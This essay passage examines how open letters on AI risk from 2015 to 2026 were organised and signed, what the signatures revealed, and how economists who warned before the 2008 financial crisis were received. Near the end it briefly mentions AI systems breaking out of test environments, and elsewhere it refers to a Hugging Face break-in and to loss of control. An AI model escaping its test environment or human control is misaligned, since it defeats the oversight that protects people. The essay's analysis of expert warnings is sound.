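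Well-known signers also vouch for the others. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the organisers of the May 2023 statement first showed it to a few eminent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and that it then reached the leading AI companies, where some employees signed. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, agreeing with an able colleague makes an expert look able, and few observers would doubt Hinton's ability.

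Signing a short text commits a person to little. The May 2023 statement had 22 words and proposed no remedy, so people could sign it while disagreeing about particular dangers and what to do about them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Roose that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message.

Signers also learn where their colleagues stand. Employees of Google and OpenAI gave this reason for a 2026 letter about military uses of AI. They accused US officials of trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, a strategy they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

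Joint letters don't reduce every penalty for speaking out. If a company can take back shares from one former employee who criticises it, it can also take them back from a hundred who sign a letter together. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a joint letter asking for protection from retaliation. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

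### Publishing only when enough people have signed

Some people won't sign a joint letter without knowing how many others will. The organiser can reassure them by promising to publish nothing unless enough people sign. Suppose that 100 researchers share a worry and none of them would sign alone. The number who sign might depend on the minimum that the organiser announces.

| Minimum number of names | Researchers willing to sign on that condition | Result |
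|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No letter |
| 20 | 10 | No letter |
| 50 | 60 | A letter with 60 names |
| 80 | 75 | No letter |

A minimum of 20 signatures is too low for most potential signers, and 80 is more than will ever sign. The organiser has to guess at the right number because she doesn't know how many co-signers each person wants. She could instead ask each person to name their own minimum, and then publish the longest list of signatures that meets the minimum of everyone on it.

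The Big Lid's *How it works* describes a local website in Cambridge that uses a fixed minimum. Residents promise to support a proposal to the city council if at least 500 others do, and confirm the promise by email. Until enough people have done so, the letter stays a draft and the site reveals no names. Signers have to trust the site's owners to keep the list secret, which would matter much more to a worried employee of an AI company than to someone with a view on local planning.

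None of the main letters about AI seems to have come with such a promise. But their organisers collected signatures before publication, which gives early signers some of the same protection. Struckman and Kupiec report that the organisers of the pause letter personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry weeks before it came out.

Letters can also make it easier to speak by allowing anonymous signatures. In July 2026, employees of AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the means to slow AI development, without giving their names. GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the day it came out and counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Almost a quarter had withheld their names, although senior executives at several companies had given theirs. Some may have feared their employers or colleagues, and others may only have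 wanted to avoid messages from strangers.

### Five letters

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Tegmark helped to found, organised three of the five letters in the table.

| Date | What the signers asked for | How they described the danger | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research to make AI "robust and beneficial" | Unspecified "pitfalls" | 11,251 |
| March 2023 | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | An "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody can understand or reliably control | Over 50,000 within two months |
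| May 2023 | Making the risk a "global priority" | Extinction | Over 350 at launch |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Only implied by the conditions for lifting the ban | 134,015 |
| July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development | AI advancing faster than people can understand or control it | Over 1,200 by the next day |

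The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) followed a private conference of AI leaders and researchers from other fields, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who ran the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Almost anyone could agree with its main demand, that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". Its prominent signatories included Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, who both dismissed fears of superintelligence in later articles, as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Paul Christiano, then a Berkeley graduate student.

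The pause letter of March 2023 asked companies to pause some AI development, and Roose noted that few people from the leading AI laboratories signed it. Two months later the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement that named extinction as a risk but did not ask their companies to do anything in particular. Other signers included experts on pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but no leaders of Meta. Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, also signed.

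The October 2025 statement was the most demanding of the five. Its signers included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and right. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The statement has 134,015 signatures, so most must have come from people outside AI research.

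*Pacing the Frontier* came from inside the AI companies, and its signers included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and the statement doesn't mention extinction. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

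Insiders will apparently sign a strong description of the danger or a request for preparations, but are much less willing to sign a demand that their employers stop. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the 2026 organisers for saying about as much as they could without losing important signatures. He thought it helped that they avoided words such as "pause" and did not state the full danger.

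Nate Soares of MIRI, whom thezvi quotes, called the result "softpedaling". He objected in particular to the phrase "emerging risks". A reader might take it to mean AI models that break into other companies' computers, while a signer might mean machines that replace humanity. If Soares is right, the organisers made signing easier partly by letting worried people say less than they believed.

Letters can also become harsher. In November 2026, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a "misanthropic statement" that called Anthropic reckless just before it sold shares to the public. Tegmark and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl were among them, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Even a very worried Anthropic employee could hardly have signed it without resigning.

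### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signers of the pause letter why they signed. In spring 2023 they emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, including interviews with 21 people, and participants approved how the paper represented them. The paper was written for a course and was not peer-reviewed.

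Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who had also signed the 2015 letter, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

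People signed the letter because they thought AI was developing too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Benjamin Rosman, a professor in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a letter, but that on average it matched what he believed. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

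So the signatures did reveal a worry these people already held, about the speed of AI development. A newspaper reader who took them as votes for a pause, or as evidence that each signer feared extinction, would have been badly misled. The sample may exaggerate the difference between what signers believed and what such a reader would infer, since people with reservations have more reason to explain themselves to an interviewer. It covers at most 37 of more than 50,000 signers, though the students approached early signers, who were more likely to be experts.

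The May 2023 statement was one sentence long, so a signature on it is much better evidence of concern about extinction than a signature on a longer letter, which someone could sign while disagreeing with almost every line. A signature still doesn't show how large the signer thought the risk was, since someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both want to make reducing it a priority.

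### What a thousand names are worth

Eminent early signers make it safer for others to sign, but they also make the later signatures less independent. If 990 of a thousand signers signed because they trusted the other ten, the letter represents about ten independent judgements, though readers may count a thousand. If the organiser kept the early names secret, the signatures would be more independent but probably fewer.

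When a chief executive signs a joint letter, employees may even have a reason to sign too. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, compared the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* with each company's staff count on LinkedIn. By the first evening, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its founders had signed. But the company has long attracted people who worry about AI, so its higher share doesn't show that employees signed because their leaders did.

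By the same figures, about 96% of the employees at these companies hadn't signed. Many of them work in sales or administration, and some may not have heard of the letter on its first day. Still, a much larger share of researchers reported a substantial risk in AI Impacts' confidential surveys, so signatures probably undercount worried people and include some who are only mildly concerned.

A vague text can also hide disagreement. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the 2026 signers disagree with one another. For example, at OpenAI, Leo Gao wrote that people must coordinate a slowdown to survive, Dean Ball didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, and a colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping.

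The organisers partly solved this problem by publishing signers' personal comments beside their names, so readers can see how far each commenter agreed with the letter. But on the first day only 70 of the 1,134 signers had left a comment. The other signatures remain as hard to interpret as Vardi's was before Struckman and Kupiec asked him about it.

### When signing brings criticism

A letter can also raise the cost of speaking, by giving critics a single target and linking each signer to everyone else on the list. Struckman and Kupiec describe the reaction to the pause letter as "explosive", and say that people scrutinised the institute behind it and even the signers' identities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the dangers it described "sci-fi". A professor who was mainly worried about misinformation could end up defending Musk's views on extinction. Two months later, a critic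 quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* dismissed the Center for AI Safety's statement as "self-serving hype".

Some signers expected objections. When viemccoy announced that he had signed in 2026, he told his followers who want faster progress that he knew it wouldn't "sit right with everyone", and promised to fight any permanent pause. Others with similar followers may have decided not to sign. Criticism of one letter can also deter people from signing the next, although over 350 people signed the extinction statement two months after the pause letter was heavily criticized.

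### Did people speak more freely afterwards?

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both signed the 2015 letter, but neither began to warn publicly of extinction until 2023. Their worries were new in 2023, so they had not been hiding them when they signed the earlier letter. Hinton, at least, had also spoken to the press before he signed the May 2023 statement.

The statement may have done more for people with less freedom to talk. Hendrycks told Roose that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", a mistake that a long list of names could correct. One reader of an online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, later credited it with making extinction an acceptable subject, and described using it in talks to charities, business leaders and officials. This reader was evidently already willing to raise the subject, and the statement made audiences more willing to listen.

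The most suggestive case came in 2026, when Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Andreas Kirsch signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks before making far blunter statements in September. The letter could have shown them how many colleagues would support them. But they signed it a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and all three may have been growing more frightened regardless of the letter.

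Sam Altman's record suggests that signing has little lasting effect on some people. He signed the extinction statement in 2023 but later began to play down the risk in public, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy*. After the Hugging Face breach, he said that companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). His public position seems to have depended more on events and his company's circumstances than on having signed the statement.

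Meta also changed. Its leaders were missing from the 2023 statement, but its chief scientist signed in July 2026, and in November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Wang had joined the company only in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, so the change may be due more to new leaders than to existing leaders becoming more willing to speak.

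Nobody seems to have properly tested whether joint letters make experts more likely to speak out. Signatory lists are public and dated, so a researcher could compare what signers published or told reporters before and after signing with what similar colleagues who did not sign said over the same period. That would probably still overstate the effect, because people may sign when they are already about to speak out. Organisers could avoid this problem by inviting people in random order and checking whether those who heard about the letter early began to speak sooner than those who heard late.

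## Economists before the 2008 financial crisis

Nobody can yet say whether the AI researchers who dismissed the danger were wrong. Economists faced a similar choice about whether to warn before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and in their case the danger was real. American house prices peaked in 2006 and then fell, many borrowers stopped repaying, and the losses spread to banks around the world that had bought or insured their mortgages. The crisis surprised most economists, but a few had warned of it, and there is a good record of what they said and how their colleagues reacted.

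### Rajan at Jackson Hole

In August 2005, central bankers and economists met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's yearly symposium. That year they were honouring Alan Greenspan, who would soon retire as chairman of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank. Raghuram Rajan, chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), was to speak about how finance had changed under Greenspan. According to Wallace (2015), in *Finder of Financial Fault Lines*, Rajan expected to find that banks had become safer, but his staff's figures suggested the opposite.

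Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, traced the problem to how fund managers were paid. Their income depended on beating their competitors, which tempted them to take risks investors couldn't see. Tail risks, which pay well most of the time and very occasionally cause enormous losses, are the easiest to hide. Suppose a fund earns an extra 2% in 19 years out of 20 and loses 50% in the other. It loses 0.6% a year on average, but in most years its manager looks better than a careful rival.

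Managers also had a reason to buy what their peers were buying, because doing so kept them from falling far behind. Rajan thought the two habits would reinforce each other in a boom, and that banks might be unable to supply cash when everyone tried to sell. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, list a 1994 paper of his among the models of reputational herding.

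He thought the changes had made the world much better off on balance, but warned that they might also have created "a greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". He argued, much as Huw Price does about AI, that people might want to take precautions against a very large loss even when it is unlikely, especially if a conclusive analysis would take a long time.

In the Kansas City Fed (2005) transcript, Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, calls the "slightly Luddite premise" of Rajan's paper "largely misguided". He compared finance with transport, in which people had gone from supplying their own power to relying on vehicles that others owned. "Luddite" is close to what Price calls an epistemic slur, but other critics answered Rajan's argument directly. Donald Kohn, a governor of the Fed, defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine" in *Comments on Raghuram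 G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). According to *The Greenspan Era* (Kahn, 2005), the Kansas City Fed's summary of the meeting, Kohn argued that new financial instruments let investors choose which risks to hold and hadn't necessarily made the whole system more fragile.

Rajan wasn't entirely alone in his concerns. Hyun Song Shin of the London School of Economics, who also commented on the paper, compared markets with the pedestrians who made London's Millennium Bridge sway by adjusting their steps at the same time. Kahn's summary describes Rajan's concerns at some length and records that participants disagreed about whether markets had become riskier.

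In the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Raghuram Rajan* (2009), Rajan said the hostility came partly from a feeling that he was spoiling Greenspan's farewell. More importantly, most of his critics believed that banks had good reason not to ruin themselves, and that the Fed could repair the damage if they did. He blamed ideology and hubris more than corruption. By this account, his critics meant what they said, and their confidence rested partly on the Fed's success in repairing the damage after the troubles of 1998 and 2001.

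Rajan was well placed to dissent. He had won a major prize for young finance researchers and had a professorship at Chicago to return to. He was also a newcomer to macroeconomics, the study of whole economies, and IMF colleagues had asked "Rajan who?" when he was appointed. His training in finance taught him to look at banks' incentives, which macroeconomists tended to take for granted.

### Warnings from Basel and New York

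Two years before Rajan's talk, Claudio Borio and William White of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, gave a warning at the same symposium. Borio and White (2004) argued in *Whither monetary and financial stability?* that dangerous booms in credit and asset prices could build up even while inflation was low.

White had been at odds with Greenspan for years. According to Der Spiegel's *Inequality, Market Chaos and Angry Voters* (2016), he was criticising the Fed's loose monetary policy as early as 1996. *The Man Nobody Wanted to Hear* (Balzli and Schiessl, 2009) reports that central bankers preferred to listen to Greenspan. White's job was to advise central bankers, so they heard his warning but weren't persuaded.

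A simple cascade does not easily explain this, because the cascades that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe are fragile, and White was at least as well informed as most of his listeners. They may have thought his evidence poor, or they may have given one another's confidence too much weight, as many laboratory participants did.

In September 2006, Nouriel Roubini of New York University told an audience at the IMF that a collapse in housing would lead to a deep recession. According to Stephen Mihm's 2008 profile of him in the New York Times Magazine, the audience was sceptical, and a fellow economist objected that Roubini had used no mathematical model and was a habitual naysayer.

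### Shiller's two explanations

Robert Shiller, a Yale economist, had predicted the end of the stock-market boom in 2000 and was warning about housing by 2005. In 2008 he wrote two newspaper columns on why so few experts had seen the housing bubble, and gave a different explanation in each.

Shiller's March 2008 column, *How a Bubble Stayed Under the Radar*, applies the 1992 cascade model to house buyers whose private information is right 60% of the time. Shiller reports that the group ends up wrong 37% of the time, or about 31% if buyers follow their own information when the evidence is tied instead of tossing a coin. He suggests that a cascade may have led Greenspan to suppress his own doubts about the stock market in the 1990s.

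Shiller says it is clear that a cascade helped to create the housing bubble, but he offers no evidence of what buyers privately believed. The 1992 model also fits housing imperfectly, because it assumes that a choice costs the same however many people have already made it. House buyers push up the price for those who follow, which should discourage anyone whose own information is unfavourable.

In November 2008, in *Challenging the Crowd in Whispers, Not Shouts*, Shiller described something closer to reputational herding. From 1990 until 2004 he sat on a panel advising the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He warned the panel about bubbles in stocks and housing, but "very gently", because he feared that the group would ostracise or drop him. He drew on the psychologist Irving Janis, who argued in *Groupthink* (1972) that members of expert panels censor their own doubts to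 keep their influence.

In 2005, after leaving the panel, Shiller wrote more plainly in a new edition of his book *Irrational Exuberance* that falling prices could bankrupt households and then financial institutions, and might cause a worldwide recession. He remembered fearing that people would call him alarmist, and they did. He had been bold enough to discuss bubbles partly because other behavioural economists, who study how psychology affects markets, supported him. This fits Caviola and colleagues' experiments.

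He also reported that many mainstream economists had told him in casual conversation that they, too, noticed the contagious excitement that drives bubbles, but that very few would discuss it professionally. This is one of the clearest accounts of experts saying in private what they wouldn't say in public. But an economist can notice excitement among house buyers without expecting banks to collapse, so his account doesn't show that many economists were hiding a fear of disaster.

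Shiller admitted that he still didn't quite know why economists found worries about bubbles overblown. He thought it had something to do with their training, which covered little psychology, and with their pride in being rational. Jim Devine, who forwarded the column to an economists' mailing list, offered a simpler explanation, that economists generally believed in markets and nobody wanted to spoil a boom that was making influential people rich. He added that Shiller had left out Dean Baker, an economist who had been warning loudly about the bubble.

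### What the inquiries found

In November 2008, the Queen visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. The British Academy brought together economists, officials and bankers to discuss an answer, and in July 2009 the economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy wrote to her on its behalf. They said many people had foreseen a crisis, though nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and ferocity. In their account, each bank and regulator had seemed to be doing its own job well, and few people had added up the risks to the whole system. They blamed a failure of collective imagination, along with wishful thinking and hubris.

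David Colander and seven co-authors were harsher in *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of Academic Economics* (2009). They argued that the profession's standard models left out the most important factors, such as people's changing expectations and the connections between institutions. An economist who relied on such a model could sincerely report no sign of trouble. Colander and his co-authors thought economists had neglected their duty to tell the public about their models' limits.

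The strongest official evidence of self-censorship comes from a 2011 study by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office of the Fund's work from 2004 to 2007. The evaluators studied documents and interviewed staff, board members and national officials. They blamed groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to reason within one set of assumptions without questioning them. They also found that staff had hesitated to challenge the authorities of rich countries, whose central banks had better data and employed many excellent economists. In this, the staff resembled the doctoral student who assumes that eminent seniors must have an answer.

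The evaluators also found that staff feared the consequences of contradicting their superiors, and that some senior people thought strongly contrarian views could ruin a career. Staff noticed that nobody suffered for a conventional judgement that proved wrong, which put them in the position of Keynes's banker. Rajan's warning had little influence on the Fund's work, even though he was its chief economist.

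The interviews took place after the crash, when "I was afraid to say so" was a more flattering explanation than "I missed it". Some who claimed to have held back may have convinced themselves afterward that they had known. Staff did have reason to be afraid, but the interviews can't show how many had concerns to report.

In a 2011 Project Syndicate column, *Why Did Economists Not Foresee the Crisis?*, Rajan concluded that many economists "simply were not paying attention". He rejected the idea that the financial system had bribed economists to stay silent, and doubted that poor models or ideology was the main reason. Foreseeing the crisis required knowledge of several specialities, he wrote, but the profession rewards careful, narrow work. Most academics also leave forecasting to others, because forecasts are often wrong and can hurt a reputation. Reputation matters in this account too, but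 it keeps people from looking at the danger, much as Price's reputation trap does.

### What people did with their own money

A person's own purchases are better evidence of past beliefs than a later interview. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong used this idea to study 400 managers in securitization, the business of bundling mortgages and other loans into investments. If these managers had secretly known that housing was in a bubble, they should have sold their own homes, or at least put off buying, before prices fell.

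Cheng, Raina and Xiong used public records to compare the managers' home purchases and sales with those of lawyers who didn't specialise in property and stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders. On average, the managers neither timed the market well nor behaved cautiously between 2004 and 2006. Some groups were particularly aggressive, buying second homes or moving to more expensive ones.

The home purchases of these mid-level finance managers are strong evidence against the idea that the people closest to the bubble knew about it and kept quiet. The managers had no audience to impress when they bought a house, and they lost their own money. But the study can't show how they became so confident. They might have copied one another, believed what their pay encouraged them to believe, or misjudged the market. The result also doesn't apply directly to academic economists.

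The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia regularly asks professional forecasters for probabilities and publishes their answers under code numbers instead of names. Forecasters who secretly expected a disaster could therefore have said so at little risk to their reputations. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that in November 2007 the forecasters gave the American economy only about a 3% chance of shrinking in 2008. This suggests that most economists were probably sincerely mistaken and that only a minority held back their doubts.

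### Counting the prophets

In 2009 the Dutch economist Dirk Bezemer identified 12 people who had seen the crisis coming, including Roubini, Shiller, Baker and the Australian economist Steve Keen. He counted only those who had publicly predicted that trouble in housing would cause a recession, explained their reasoning and given some indication of timing. He thought many of them shared the method of following the growth of debt and the flow of money between parts of the economy.

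His list doesn't include Rajan or White. Rajan had warned of a risk. He told the Minneapolis Fed that he had thought a crisis possible, but never one so severe, and that he couldn't tell whether banks were taking excessive risks.

Bezemer started with people who were right, so he couldn't say how many others had reasoned similarly and been wrong. Later forecasts by economists who had foreseen the crisis are a reason for caution. By October 2022 Roubini had forecast a deep American recession by the end of that year and called those who expected a mild slowdown "delusional", according to Fortune (2022). No such recession came. In early 2016 White warned that the situation was worse than in 2007, according to the International Business Times' *Financial apocalypse*, but no comparable crisis followed that year. Neither error shows that the earlier warning was a lucky guess, but an official who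 had acted on every such warning would have acted too often.

People discount warnings from someone they know as a pessimist. In *Robert Shiller, the Cassandra of capitalism*, the editor of the Yale Alumni Magazine admitted to reading Shiller's column on a possible recession in October 2007 and thinking that he was a well-known pessimist and things would probably be fine. According to Grove (2008), in *World According To … Robert Shiller*, Barron's had called him "the new Dr. Doom" when he predicted the fall in share prices. The nickname stuck even after prices fell as he had predicted.

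Rajan warned against reading too much into Shiller's success, because "there are always naysayers, and they are often wrong". He pointed out that most economists had thought a general fall in house prices unlikely. The Noahpinion blog post *The Wrongness of Raghuram Rajan* (2011) called this argument circular because it treats economists' failure to predict the crisis as proof that nobody could have predicted it.

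The objection has force, especially if Rajan was right that many economists weren't paying attention, because their failure would then be weak evidence that the crisis was hard to foresee. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, experts can share the blame for a mistake because observers make the same inference, that a mistake made by many was hard to avoid.

### Economists and AI researchers compared

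Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison between these economists and AI researchers. The most obvious difference is that financial crises had precedents. The economists who gathered at Jackson Hole in 2005 had lived through a collapse of American savings banks, a Mexican currency crisis and an Asian financial crisis. To dismiss the danger, they had to believe that rich countries had outgrown such crises. White, in *Past financial crises, the current financial turmoil* (2008), blamed very rapid credit growth "as on many previous occasions". No machine has ever permanently escaped human control, so AI researchers who doubt this will happen have no record of disasters to explain away. Their calm is easier to excuse but less reassuring, because economists missed a kind of disaster that had happened many times, and one that has never happened could be easier to miss.

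Economists also had numbers to watch, including credit growth, banks' finances and the price of houses compared with rents, but they disagreed about what the numbers meant. Shiller cites a 2004 paper in which Joshua Gallin, a Fed economist, noted that the rent-price ratio might tempt one to see a bubble, then listed reasons not to conclude there was one. Researchers can measure what AI systems can do, and by 2026 they could point to cases in which systems had broken out of test environments. But they have no accepted way to estimate the probability of a permanent loss of control from these observations, so a warning about AI depends more on the warner's judgement than an economist's warning did.

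Some eminent economists gave warnings before the 2008 crisis. VoxEU's *Economists, economics, and the crisis* names Rajan, the BIS economists and Roubini among those whose warnings "went unheeded", and two of those warnings came from inside the institutions responsible for monitoring the financial system. Early warnings about AI, by contrast, came mostly from people outside the field, and leading AI researchers joined them in large numbers only around 2023. If fear for their reputations delayed AI researchers, removing that fear would have produced more warnings, but the economists' experience suggests that many colleagues would have heard them and carried on as before.

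Money probably matters more in AI than it did among economists before the crisis. Rajan told the Minneapolis Fed that regulators tend to see the world as the firms they regulate do, though he doubted that corruption was the main cause of the crisis. Banks paid some academic economists as advisers, but most professors would have lost little if the mortgage business had shrunk. Many leading AI researchers work for and own shares in the companies that build the systems. The securitization managers had a similar stake in their industry, and they seem to have sincerely believed in the boom.

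Events soon proved the economists right. The crisis began two years after Rajan's speech, and within a year or so of Roubini's. White had waited longer, but Balzli and Schiessl reported in 2009, a year after he retired, that he was flying between conferences and government offices that wanted his advice. Roubini was by then becoming a household name, according to an IMF profile (2009). Rajan became governor of India's central bank in 2013. Being right against the consensus clearly helped their reputations, contrary to what Keynes said about investors.

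Robert Shiller softened his warnings to the New York Fed's advisory panel even though he could expect to learn within a few years whether he was right. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have been warning about AI for more than twenty years, and events have not yet shown whether they are right. An AI researcher who may never find out has more reason than Shiller had to soften her warnings.
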